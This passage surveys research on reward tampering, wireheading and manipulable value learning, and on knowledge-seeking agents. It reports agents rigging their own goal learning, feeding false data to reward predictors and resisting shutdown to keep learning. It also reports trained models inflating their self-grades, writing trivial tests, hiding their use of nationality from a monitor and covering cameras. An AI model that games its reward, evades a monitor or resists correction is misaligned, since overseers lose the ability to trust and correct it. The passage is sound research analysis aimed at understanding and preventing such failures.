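He also proposes an agent that switches from one utility function to another and receives compensation for the switch. When it changes from $u$ to $v$, its utility becomes

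$$v - \mathbb{E}[v \mid \text{switch}] + \mathbb{E}[u \mid \text{no switch}]$$

Suppose the agent expects 6 units of $u$ if it keeps its goal and 2 units of $v$ if it switches. After the switch, its expected utility is 2 − 2 + 6 = 6, so it neither seeks nor resists the change. But before the switch, it ignores what it will value later, so it would destroy everything that matters under $v$ for a tiny gain in $u$.

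### Riggable and influenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes learning processes that an agent can push in a chosen direction from those it can merely affect. Its reward functions assign a number to a complete history, so they are utility functions over histories.

A learning process is unriggable if the expected utility function is the same whatever policy $\pi$ the agent follows:

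$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_u P(u \mid h)\, u \quad \text{does not depend on } \pi$$

A process is uninfluenceable if the environment alone determines how probable each utility function is, and the agent's history only helps it to infer which environment $\mu$ it is in:

$$P(u \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(u \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because a Bayesian agent cannot expect its beliefs about the environment to move in a particular direction.

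In the paper's main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The parent's answer determines the child's goal. The banker's goal is easier to satisfy and brings a utility of 10, compared with 1 for the doctor's.

| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, on either career with equal probability | ½ | ½ | Uninfluenceable |
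| Each parent independently gives either answer with equal probability | ½ | ½ | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

In the riggable case, the child chooses the goal by choosing whom to ask. Suppose asking the mother carries a penalty of 1 under both goals. The child still asks her and gets 9 instead of 1, although asking the father is better under either goal.

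An unriggable process can go badly wrong if the agent can influence it. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess agent that plays white if a coin lands heads and black if it lands tails. It normally gets its reward if its side wins, but before the toss it can reverse this rule and get the reward if its opponent wins. Either way, there is a 50% chance that the agent's goal will be a win for white, so the process is unriggable. But the agent reverses the rule because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

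They also prove that any unriggable process is equivalent, in expectation, to an uninfluenceable one over a large enough set of environments. This does not remove the problem, because the equivalent process leads to the same behaviour. It may also involve utility functions that nobody intended. For the independent parents, if both would say "banker", the equivalent function is 1.5 times the banker's utility minus half the doctor's.

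### Learning from what would have happened

One can make any learning process uninfluenceable by replacing what the agent learns with what it would have learned under a fixed default policy. Suppose the agent's goal is whatever somebody writes on a note an hour from now. The agent can then choose its own goal by forging the note. If its goal is instead what that person would have written had nobody switched the agent on, a forged note gives it no information about the goal.

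*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) applies this idea to a robot at a concert. The robot gives wristbands to people who look old enough to drink. Later, it earns a point for each drink it sells to someone with a wristband and loses a point for each one it sells to someone without. Human staff check 1% of the people whose ID the robot has not checked, and the robot loses a point for each mistake they find.

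Somebody who looks too young has a one-in-three chance of being an adult. Giving this person a wristband is worth about 0.99, because the robot will probably sell them a drink and avoid the check. Refusing is worth 0, so the robot gives everybody a wristband. The solution is to base the reward for drinks on whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had checked every ID. That depends only on the customer's age, so handing out wristbands no longer helps.

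Armstrong and colleagues tested a similar solution for the child's choice of career. On a small grid, the father is one square west of the agent and the mother is two squares east. Money, one square north, is worth 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope, one square south, is worth 1 to a doctor. The agent loses 0.1 with each move. If it asks neither parent, it gives both goals a probability of ½. The default policy is to ask the mother, so her answer counts as correct.

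| Parents' answers | What the ordinary agent learns to do | Value by its own estimate | Value by the mother's answer | Value for the counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
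| Always the same, but unknown | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent makes a pointless trip to hear an answer it can already predict. In the second, it avoids hearing an answer it can predict because that would give it a goal that is harder to satisfy.

The counterfactual agent's designers must define asking and choose a suitable default policy in advance, which leaves little room for correction. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running.

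### Full histories

Everitt and Hutter extend the analysis from a single action to full histories. At each step, the agent receives an observation and some data from a human, such as a demonstration or a stated preference. A reward predictor uses these data to evaluate whole series of actions and observations. They compare three ways to choose the data for evaluating a plan:

- A stationary reward function uses only the data received so far.
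- A dynamic reward function also uses the data that the agent expects to receive if it follows the plan.
- A counterfactual reward function uses the data that a default policy would have produced.

The motive to corrupt data can be isolated by comparing two plans that lead to the same actions and observations with the same probabilities, but to different data. An agent that values the plans differently has a "direct incentive" to corrupt its data.

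The stationary function creates no such incentive in an ignorant agent, which plans as if its goal will never change. But this agent also doesn't expect to be corrected. If it knows that people object to stealing but the predictor has not yet learned this, it may start to steal and stop only when they complain. A realistic agent with a stationary function would try to block new data.

With the dynamic function, the agent expects the complaint and may never start. It also no longer needs to block learning to protect its goal. But if the predictor treats all its input as accurate, the agent can raise its reward by feeding the predictor false data.

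One way to prevent this is to use a single Bayesian belief for both planning and learning the reward. Another is to keep the predictor separate and test each plan. With $\xi$ for the agent's belief, $\hat\xi$ for the predictor's and $h'$ for a possible continuation of the history, a plan $\pi$ passes if

$$\hat\xi(R \mid h_{<t}) = \sum_{h'} \xi(h' \mid h_{<t}, \pi)\; \hat\xi(R \mid h_{<t}h')$$

for every possible true reward function $R$. The plan must not be expected to change the predictor's opinion in any particular direction. This extends the consistency condition to many steps. The proof requires a stricter version, in which the equation holds separately for each possible series of future actions and observations, much as Armstrong requires his equation to hold given every fact. If the agent can predict exactly what the predictor will learn, there may be no plan that passes.

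The counterfactual function needs neither a Bayesian predictor nor a test, but the agent can't ask for information that its default policy would not have collected.

An agent with no direct incentive to corrupt its data may still do so by accident and then keep doing it. Everitt and Hutter describe an action that adds a false record to the data, which assigns the maximum reward to repeating that action. An agent with a stationary function that takes this action once may then repeat it forever. Reports about the action from other situations could discourage it, as in decoupled feedback, but a more destructive action could overwrite those reports too.

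## Agents that seek knowledge instead of reward

A knowledge-seeking agent's utility is what it learns about its environment, whereas a value learner collects evidence because knowing the right utility function helps it score well later. The designer of a knowledge-seeking agent doesn't have to supply rewards or specify a goal such as a clean floor. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) presented this agent as halfway between Solomonoff induction, which only predicts, and AIXI, which also acts. In the journal version, Orseau (2014) argues that AIXI is not fully autonomous because a "teacher" has to define its rewards.

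The design also removes the conflict between exploration and exploitation. A reward maximiser has to divide its time between collecting the rewards it knows about and looking for better ones, while a knowledge-seeking agent only has to explore.

Orseau told Luke Muehlhauser in the 2013 interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* that knowledge, unlike reward, "cannot be faked by manipulating the environment". An agent that writes its own percepts already knows what it will write, so it learns nothing from reading them. Orseau thought knowledge might be the only non-trivial utility with this property. Whether he is right depends on how one measures knowledge.

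### Three measures of learning

Orseau's first two measures count surprise. They use $\xi(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$, the probability that the agent's belief gave to the percept it then received. For the "square" agent and the "Shannon" agent, the utility of a percept is

$$u_{\text{square}} = -\,\xi(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t), \qquad u_{\text{Shannon}} = -\log_2 \xi(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$$

A percept with a probability of ½ has a utility of −0.5 for the square agent and 1 bit for the Shannon agent. A one-in-a-million percept has a utility of almost 0, the maximum, for the square agent and about 20 bits for the Shannon agent, whose utility has no upper limit.

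Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, instead measure how much a percept reduces the agent's uncertainty about which environment it is in. The entropy of the agent's weights, $\mathrm{Ent}(w) = -\sum_\nu w(\nu)\log_2 w(\nu)$, is zero when a single environment has all the weight, and grows as the weight spreads over more of them. The information gain from a percept is

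$$u_{\text{gain}} = \mathrm{Ent}\big(w(\cdot \mid h_{<t})\big) - \mathrm{Ent}\big(w(\cdot \mid h_{1:t})\big)$$

To choose an action, the agents average these utilities over the percepts that might follow. With the history left out for brevity, the averages are

$$-\sum_e \xi(e)^2, \qquad -\sum_e \xi(e)\log_2 \xi(e), \qquad \sum_\nu w(\nu)\, D(\nu \,\|\, \xi)$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The third average is large when the candidate environments make predictions that differ from one another, and so from their mixture. Writing out the divergence shows how it relates to the second:

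$$\underbrace{-\sum_e \xi(e)\log_2 \xi(e)}_{\text{expected surprise}} = \underbrace{\sum_\nu w(\nu)\, D(\nu \,\|\, \xi)}_{\text{expected information gain}} + \underbrace{\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\mathrm{Ent}(\nu)}_{\text{expected noise}}$$

Here $\mathrm{Ent}(\nu)$ is the entropy of the next percept for an agent that knows it is in environment $\nu$. This entropy is zero in a deterministic environment, so if every candidate environment is deterministic, the Shannon agent and the information-gain agent have the same objective.

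### A cupboard and a coin

Suppose a robot considers two worlds. A cupboard contains a broom in the first, which has probability 0.8, and is empty in the second. The robot can open the cupboard and find out for certain. It can peek through the keyhole, which gives the right answer three times out of four. Or it can toss a fair coin, which has the same odds in both worlds.

| Action | Probabilities of the two percepts | Expected square utility | Expected Shannon utility (bits) | Expected information gain (bits) |
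|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the cupboard | 0.8, 0.2 | −0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Peek through the keyhole | 0.65, 0.35 | −0.545 | 0.93 | 0.12 |
| Toss the coin | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The square and Shannon agents both toss the coin. They also prefer the blurred view through the keyhole to opening the door, because the blur makes the percept harder to predict. The information-gain agent prefers opening the door, then looking through the keyhole, then tossing the coin.

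The Shannon agent never opens the cupboard, even with more time. Over ten steps, ten coin tosses are worth 10 bits to it, while opening the cupboard once and tossing the coin nine times is worth 9.72 bits. The information-gain agent opens the cupboard at once. After that it is indifferent between all its actions, because it has nothing left to learn.

A single percept can have a negative information gain. If the robot peeks and sees no broom, its probability for the broom falls from 0.8 to 0.57, so its uncertainty rises by 0.26 bits. But the average gain over possible percepts is never negative. Over a lifetime, the gains add up to the initial uncertainty minus the final uncertainty, so an agent that starts with finite uncertainty can gain only a finite total.

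### What the convergence theorems cover

Orseau proved in 2011 that his knowledge-seeking agent is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of horizon functions, meaning that the value of its policy, measured by its own utility, converges to the highest value attainable. The result for the square and Shannon agents covers all computable deterministic environments.

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) states the same guarantee for the information-gain agent in deterministic environments, and Aslanides states it for stochastic ones as well. This agent also learns to predict the results of actions it does not take. AIXI lacks this property because once it considers its policy good enough, it may never test the alternatives.

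Even so, the information-gain agent may never identify its environment. Aslanides gives the example of the hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. No experiment before Tuesday can refute it, and there is always a similar hypothesis with a later date.

The theorems also require care with semimeasure loss. Leike and Hutter show this with two environments that contain no noise in the usual sense, since each returns a fixed percept or nothing at all. The agent considers them equally likely and plans for one step:

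| Action | Percept in the first environment | Percept in the second environment | Chance that any percept arrives | Entropy before normalisation (bits) | Entropy after normalisation (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.432 | 1 |
| $b$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Only action $a$ can distinguish the two environments, but an entropy-seeking agent with an unnormalised belief chooses $b$ because it treats its uncertainty about whether a percept will arrive as something it could learn. Normalising the belief fixes this, so Leike and Hutter normalise it in their definitions of both entropy-seeking and information-seeking agents.

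Normalisation has a drawback if the missing probability stands for death. Action $a$ then kills the agent nine times out of ten, but the normalised belief gives death a probability of zero, so the agent plans as if it were certain to survive.

### The noisy tile

Aslanides compared the three agents in AIXIjs, on a 10 × 10 grid with walls. In one experiment, he placed a noise source next to the starting square. The source emitted random percepts from such a large set that each one was less probable than anything the agent expected to find elsewhere. The square and Shannon agents stayed to watch the noise and stopped exploring. The information-gain agent explored the grid normally.

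Aslanides designed this grid to trap the two agents, but they also had trouble in an ordinary one, where the only source of randomness was a dispenser that gave reward on 75% of steps. He measured the share of reachable squares that each agent had visited after 200 steps, averaged over 50 runs, and tried two kinds of model. With the first, the agent knows the map and that there is exactly one dispenser, while with the second, it learns about each square separately.

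| Agent | One dispenser, known map | Each square separate |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 77% | 99% |
| Square | 66% | 87% |
| Shannon | 66% | 73% |

With the first model, an agent has nothing left to learn once it has found the dispenser. The information-gain agent then wanders at random and happens to visit a few new squares. The other two stay on the dispenser because it is the only unpredictable thing on the grid. With the second model, finding one dispenser gives no information about the remaining squares, so all three agents have a reason to keep exploring. Aslanides attributes the Shannon agent's weaker result to its utility having no upper limit, which his planning algorithm needs to work properly.

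With the first model, the square and Shannon agents collected more reward than an agent that maximises reward with the same belief and planner, and this result remains unexplained. The grid's source of noise happened to be its source of reward too, which helped these two agents, but the reward maximiser should still have done at least as well. Aslanides considered a programming error and a quirk of the planner but found both implausible. Small differences between agents in these experiments therefore deserve some caution, although the noise trap itself follows directly from the formulas.

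### Back to the delusion box

Ring and Orseau gave their knowledge-seeking agent the utility $u(h) = -\rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the total weight of the candidate environments that fit the history $h$. The utility counts only at a single future step, so the agent tries to rule out as many candidates as possible by then. This agent is a version of the square agent.

The argument concerns an optimal agent, which plans with knowledge of its true environment but still scores itself by how much an agent without that knowledge would have learned. Suppose this agent programs the delusion box to show a particular image. Every candidate environment with a working box predicts that image, so seeing it rules out none of them. If these candidates have a combined weight of $2^{-10}$, $\rho(h)$ cannot fall below $2^{-10}$ while the box hides the world. If the true environment has weight $2^{-1000}$,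 observing the world can reduce $\rho(h)$ much further. The agent therefore does not use the box, except perhaps occasionally.

The argument assumes that the agent's program determines what the box shows. But a program can pass on randomness from elsewhere, such as by copying the static from a detuned television. Suppose there are eight possible images and the robot already understands its box. It can also look into a room it has not seen. The room would show the same image every time, and the robot considers four images equally likely.

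| What the robot does | Expected square utility | Expected Shannon utility (bits) | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the box to show one fixed image | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sets the box to show a random image | −0.125 | 3 | 0 |
| Looks into a new room | −0.25 | 2 | 2 |

As Ring and Orseau argued, none of the three agents seeks the fixed image. But the square and Shannon agents seek the random images forever, because these never become predictable, and so does an agent with Ring and Orseau's utility. In ten steps, the random images reduce the probability of this last agent's history by a factor of about a billion, compared with about a million for ten new rooms. Orseau acknowledged in the interview that his 2011 agent could stare at a detuned television forever, and that one could call this self-delusion.

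The information-gain agent looks into the room. It might try the box a few times to learn how it works, but then has no further use for it. Its indifference to noise depends on how sure it is that the noise is random. Suppose the robot is 90% sure that a stream of binary digits is random, and gives the other 10% to the possibility that the stream replays a stored list of 1,000 digits. Each digit then brings an expected 0.1 bits, because it might be part of the list. The robot would visit the new room first, for 2 bits, but it might later watch all 1,000 digits. If its candidates were all deterministic, it would treat every digit as knowledge, as the Shannon agent does.

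An agent that can alter its own memory has another way to cheat. Orseau and Ring also studied agents whose memory the environment can read and write, and found that such agents generally have difficulty noticing the changes. Suppose that the robot erases its memory of the cupboard and opens it again. Under the information-gain formula, it loses 0.72 bits by forgetting and gains 0.72 by relearning, so its net gain is zero. The Shannon utility subtracts nothing for forgetting, so if the robot scored its surprise by the belief it would hold after the erasure, it could keep gaining utility from the same cupboard forever. The choice of which belief to use when evaluating the future therefore matters here too.

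### A researcher with no other goals

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, because it alone behaves as its designers intended. This is true only because the designers asked for nothing except learning. A robot with this utility would sweep a dirty floor to learn what sweeping does, but would have no reason to sweep again once it knew.

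A knowledge-seeking agent has no reason to keep things intact except to learn from them. Suppose a robot with this goal would gain 3 bits from watching an antique clock and another 8 from taking it apart, but could not put it back together. The robot would watch the clock first and then dismantle it, for a total of 11 bits. Its utility function does not include the owner's loss. People are another source of percepts, so the agent would frighten a visitor if it expected to learn more from the reaction than from a conversation.

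It treats danger to itself in a similar way. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter show that the information-gain agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. This distinguishes it from an agent that merely wants to predict well, which might jump into a trap where every observation is the same. But the knowledge-seeker has a reason to avoid the trap only because it would learn nothing there. Suppose that a robot can still learn 20 bits upstairs and 100 bits downstairs, and that each trip on the stairs destroys it with probability 0.3:

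- If it stays upstairs, it learns 20 bits.
- If it goes down at once and returns later for the rest, it has to survive the stairs twice to learn everything, so it expects 0.7 × 100 + 0.49 × 20 = 79.8 bits.
- If it finishes upstairs first, it expects 20 + 0.7 × 100 = 90 bits.

It therefore postpones the stairs until it has little left to lose, and then takes them.

An agent that wants to learn also has a reason to survive. If people switch off the robot after it has learned 10 of the 120 bits, it loses the chance to learn up to 110 more. Ring and Orseau agree that the agent must stop the environment from changing its code, since altered code might no longer choose informative actions. They argue that it is still not just a survival agent, which gets full utility simply for keeping its code. A knowledge-seeking agent with intact code gets no utility when it has nothing new to observe.

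This motive weakens in the long run because total information gain is limited. Cohen's reward maximiser could always gain from protecting its reward for another million years, but an information-gain agent that starts with finite uncertainty eventually has almost nothing left to learn. Its initial uncertainty could be enormous, though, so the limit would be little help to people who wanted to switch it off early.

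### Exploring for the sake of reward

A designer who wants an agent to do useful work can combine knowledge-seeking with reward. Lattimore's BayesExp agent compares the information it could gain over a limited period with a threshold that shrinks over time. If the expected gain is above the threshold, the agent explores for that period. Otherwise it takes one action to maximize expected reward, as AIXI would. With suitable discounting, its average shortfall from the best possible value falls to zero in every computable stochastic environment. Leike and Hutter constructed a limit-computable version with the same guarantee.

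Cohen, Catt and Hutter's *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) introduced Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, which is more likely to explore the more information it expects to gain. Its value approaches the best possible value with probability 1 in all computable probabilistic environments, provided that it plans only a bounded number of steps ahead. Nobody had previously known whether any agent could achieve this.

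Guarantees this broad require exploration, which Leike warns can lead an agent into traps from which it can't recover. Aslanides notes that in uncertain environments with traps, an asymptotically optimal agent must explore so boldly that it eventually falls into them. To see why, suppose a robot earns 0.5 per step in its room and has never opened a certain door. In one world, going through the door earns it 1 per step forever. In another, it earns 0 per step forever and can't go back.

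Until the robot opens the door, the two worlds produce the same percepts with the same probabilities. An agent that is asymptotically optimal in the first world must eventually open the door with probability 1, or it would fall short by about 0.5 per step forever. It therefore also opens the door in the second world with probability 1. This holds even if the agent considers the first world a million times less likely than the second, because the optimality guarantee covers every world in the class.

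The robot still satisfies the theorem once it is behind the door, because no policy can earn more than 0 there and its own is therefore as good as any other. Aslanides concludes that asymptotic optimality is not a particularly good standard for environments with traps. BoMAI avoids some of this danger by leaving exploration to a human mentor, although it too decides when to explore based on how much information it expects to gain.

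The same reasoning applies to the delusion box, which is part of some computable environments. If the box can deliver a reward of 1 at every step and acting without it earns less, the best policy is to use the box, so an agent such as Inq must eventually use it almost all the time. AIXI might never try the box and so never discover its rewards, but an agent that explores thoroughly will discover them. Adding curiosity to a reward maximiser therefore makes it more likely to find a way to wirehead, without reducing its incentive to do so.

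### Agents that can surprise themselves

The knowledge-seeking agents above have unlimited computing power. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, study agents that run inside their environment and so always have less capacity than it has. They propose that such an agent should maximise its "interactivity". Let $b_t$ be the agent's input and output at step $t$, and let $K$ be the length of the shortest program that produces a given sequence. Interactivity over the next $T$ steps is

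$$I_T = K(b_{t:t+T-1}) - K(b_{t:t+T-1} \mid b_{0:t-1})$$

The second term is the length of the shortest program that can use the agent's past as input. Interactivity is therefore high when the agent's future is complicated but easy to predict from its past.

If the future is 1,000 binary digits, all zeros, it has a short program with or without the past, so its interactivity is close to zero. A thousand new coin tosses have no short program in either case, so their interactivity is also close to zero. Information gain likewise gives no credit for pure noise. But if the agent has stored 1,000 coin tosses and now repeats them, the first term is about 1,000 and the second is small, so an agent could score well on interactivity by replaying recorded noise.

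No program can calculate $K$ in general, so Lewandowski and colleagues use prediction errors instead. They compare a predictor that has stopped learning with one that keeps learning, and train the agent to behave in ways that only the second can predict. They prove that an agent's interactivity depends on its capacity and that an agent that stops learning is no longer optimal.

In their experiment, the agent observed only its own actions, much as if a delusion box had replaced every percept. An agent whose policy was a deep linear network maintained its interactivity by producing actions in a slowly changing wave. A fixed predictor could follow the wave only briefly, while one that continued to learn could keep up. Networks with a standard nonlinear component produced no predictable pattern, and their interactivity collapsed.

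Orseau's argument that an agent cannot give itself new knowledge assumes that the agent already knows what it will write. The agent in this experiment had a limited predictor that had not yet learned what its own policy would do next, so it could keep giving itself something to learn. An agent with this objective could therefore do well inside a delusion box without observing the outside world.

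## What trained systems have shown

AIXI receives each reward as input and plans how to get more. Most systems trained with reinforcement learning today never perceive a reward. A training program calculates the reward after the system has acted and uses it to adjust the system's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. After training, these adjustments stop and there may be no reward.

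REINFORCE, one of the simplest of these methods, changes the parameters $\theta$ after each action by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,(r_t - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_{<t})$$

Here $b$ is a running average of recent rewards, $\eta$ sets the size of the change, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta$ points in the direction that makes the chosen action more probable. The update therefore makes the action more likely in similar situations if its reward was above average and less likely if it was below.

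Suppose a cleaning robot has a single parameter and sweeps with probability ½. With learning rate $\eta = 1$ and baseline $b = 0.5$, a reward of 1 for sweeping raises that probability to 0.56. This update doesn't require the robot to represent reward. If the robot has never jammed its sensor, the large reward for doing so has no effect on it, whereas AIXI could predict that reward and act on the prediction.

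### Turner's objection

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that agents trained by reinforcement learning will probably not care mainly about reward. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it would reliably choose to get reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. He later limited the argument to policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE, that use no model of the world.

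In his main example, a person presses a button whenever an AI puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, which are mostly about trash. The AI may later learn what the button does. But pressing it would train the AI to press buttons instead of collecting trash, so its current goals give it a reason not to. The realistic agent refused to install a constant utility function for the same reason.

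Turner also rejects the argument that, because training selects for high reward, it must produce reward optimizers. Training selects equally for anything that always accompanies the reward. If the goal is the only red object, a policy that seeks red objects does as well as one that seeks reward. Some theorems guarantee that learning converges to a reward-maximizing policy, but they require the agent to try everything, which would soon destroy a real agent. Turner accepts that AIXI would wirehead, but he knows of no real training method whose results approach AIXI in the limit.

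Paul Christiano replied that a policy that understands the world well will tend to get more reward by choosing actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. He therefore expects training to favour policies that choose actions this way over time. Suppose a supervisor misjudges one clean room in 20. A robot that only cleans gets an average reward of 0.95 per room, while one that also predicts the supervisor's mistakes can get almost 1. Lukas Finnveden similarly argued that an AI trained on human feedback can almost always do slightly better by working out what will impress the rater.

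Steve Byrnes answered that an agent might come to care about the task early in training and then avoid experiences that would change its goal. Other training pressures could also outweigh a small difference in reward. The outcome therefore depends on the algorithm and the training tasks, and can't be settled from the definition of reinforcement learning. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a 2024 discussion thread, cites the writer gwern's view that reward is the target of a broad range of algorithms and requests proofs or experiments. In his review of Turner's essay, Olli Järviniemi agrees that reward is not the target by definition but thinks some forms of reward-seeking are very likely.

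Turner revised part of his argument in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025). He had assumed that a system would learn about reward only after training had given it other goals. But language models read about reward in their training text before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He still thinks almost all the cheating that developers observe is "specification gaming", in which a system finds an unintended solution, such as writing a program that contains the expected test answers instead of calculating them.

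He also said his view would fail if ordinary training produced a system that chose reward over task completion more than 70% of the time across varied tasks and tried to influence the reward signal itself. One reader replied that OpenAI's o3 model already seems to aim to "solve the task" in a sense that includes tampering with the tests, which is closer to seeking reward than to doing what people intend. Another doubted that the distinction matters after deployment, when there is usually no reward to overwrite. A third pointed out that future systems may keep learning after they are deployed.

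### Language models that grade themselves

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting tested what happens when a model controls its own reward. They used REINFORCE to train two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds per run. The tasks were single-digit arithmetic, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Grade inflation is the model's average grade for its own answers minus their average accuracy:

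| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | Source of the reward | Grade inflation on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No | External score | – |
| Honest | Yes | External score | 0.55 |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade | 0.92 |

The last two conditions use the same prompts, so the difference of 0.37 comes from letting the grade determine the reward. In the Selfgrade condition, Llama's reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition.

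The update rule explains this result. The reward depends only on the grade, so training makes high grades more likely regardless of the quality of the answer. It makes a particular answer more likely only by chance or if that answer tends to receive a high grade. A model can still inflate its grades and answer most questions correctly, as Mistral did in arithmetic, where it got 75% of the answers right.

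Some of the apparent overconfidence in the 0.55 figure may come from the accuracy measure. Africa and Ting measured accuracy on summaries with ROUGE, which counts the overlap with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words gets a low score. Inflation was much lower for film reviews, at about 0.20 in the Selfgrade condition.

This counts as wireheading, but it is not evidence that the models sought the reward signal. They never perceived the reward, and the experiment did not test whether they knew their grades determined it.

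### A capped reward with a reset button

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, studied agents that do perceive the quantities behind part of their reward. Each agent has three needs, for exploring, picking things up and opening doors, and it observes their levels $h_k$. All three start at 0.5 and grow over time. The agent's "drive" is $D = \sum_k h_k^2$, which starts at 0.75, and its internal reward at each step is the fall in this drive:

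$$r_t^{\text{int}} = D_t - D_{t+1}$$

Over an episode, these rewards sum to the initial drive minus the final one, so they cannot exceed 0.75 in total. Some agents also have an action that resets all the needs to zero, which tampers with the reward function's input. The first use can earn 0.75, but later uses only recover what the agent has lost since the previous reset. If each need grows by 1/160 per step, the agent loses about 0.012 in the ten steps after a reset, and resetting again recovers that amount.

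The main task, DoorKey, is to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The shortest solutions have a median length of 17 steps, and solving the task in that many steps earns a further 0.976. An optimal agent would therefore press the reset button once or twice and still solve the task. Metoyer checked this on 200 layouts, where the best routes that solved the task with one or two presses were worth at least 1.46 after discounting.

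Trained agents did much worse when they had a reset action. They were trained with PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm, and a run counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of its episodes near the end of training. Adding the reset action cut the number of solved runs from 71 of 80 to 2 of 80 on the DoorKey task, and from 20 of 20 to 0 of 20 on KeyCorridor.

These agents chose among their seven actions almost at random rather than pressing the button obsessively. They pressed it on 6% to 27% of steps, depending on the setting, compared with 14% for a random agent. That was enough to collect 93% to 96% of the maximum internal reward. Metoyer suggests that frequent small rewards from pressing may have drowned out the rare reward for reaching the goal, but he did not test this explanation.

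He then charged the agents for each press. With the slower growth of needs and PPO's usual normalisation, which rescales the learning signal within each batch, the results were:

| Penalty per press | Runs that solved DoorKey | Median share of steps on which the agent pressed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

Metoyer had predicted that a penalty of 0.1 would not be enough. In the same setting, agents with no internal reward solved 11 of 20 runs, so agents did worse with an internal reward they could refill without penalty than with no internal reward.

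The experiment shows that removing the incentive to abandon a task does not guarantee that a learning algorithm will solve it. Metoyer calls the result wireheading, but it does not really show signal-seeking, because an agent that maximised its total reward would have solved the task. The evidence comes from two small grid worlds and essentially one configuration of PPO, and Metoyer did not vary the setting that encourages random behaviour.

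Some agents without a reset button instead exploited the reward by repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up again. At a fast growth rate, 18 of 20 DoorKey runs ended this way. The behavior relieved one need while the other two stayed high, so these agents exploited a poor measure but earned little reward from it.

### Letting a person supply the foresight

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a sequence of actions for its total result. It can therefore teach an agent to spend one step weakening an evaluation and later steps profiting from it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that removes this incentive. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At step $i$, the two methods maximise

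$$\text{ordinary training: } \sum_{j \ge i} \gamma^{j-i} r_j \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_i^I + r_i^A$$

where $r_i^I$ is the immediate reward and $r_i^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only from the overseer's judgement of each step. BoMAI, by comparison, plans freely within an episode and ignores only what comes after it.

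Suppose a robot can cover its camera during the first of ten steps, earning nothing at that step and 1 at each of the other nine. Cleaning earns 0.6 per step. Ordinary training without discounting favours covering the camera, which earns 9 in total, over cleaning, which earns 6. Under MONA, covering the camera earns no immediate reward and no approval from an overseer who sees no use in it, so the robot cleans. If the overseer instead calculated approval from the rewards that later arrived, covering the camera would again earn 9. Farquhar and colleagues confirm that agents can again learn multi-step exploits when approval depends on outcomes.

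They tested MONA in three environments:

- A language model writes tests for a programming problem and then a program that must pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests.
- A language model assesses loan applications while a monitor checks that it doesn't use the applicant's nationality. With ordinary training, it learned to use the nationality without alerting the monitor.
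- An agent in a grid world gets a reward for pushing a block into place. With ordinary training, it learned to block the camera and score twice.

In the programming task, ordinary training produced high observed rewards but poor results on better tests that the model had not written. MONA earned lower observed rewards but did better on those tests. In the programming and loan tasks, systems exploited a poor measure, whereas the grid world involves tampering with a sensor. Some of the grid world's agents calculate the best policy exactly, so they are much closer to the theory than a language model is. Farquhar and colleagues built all three environments to contain an exploit, so the results don't measure how often ordinary training would find one elsewhere.

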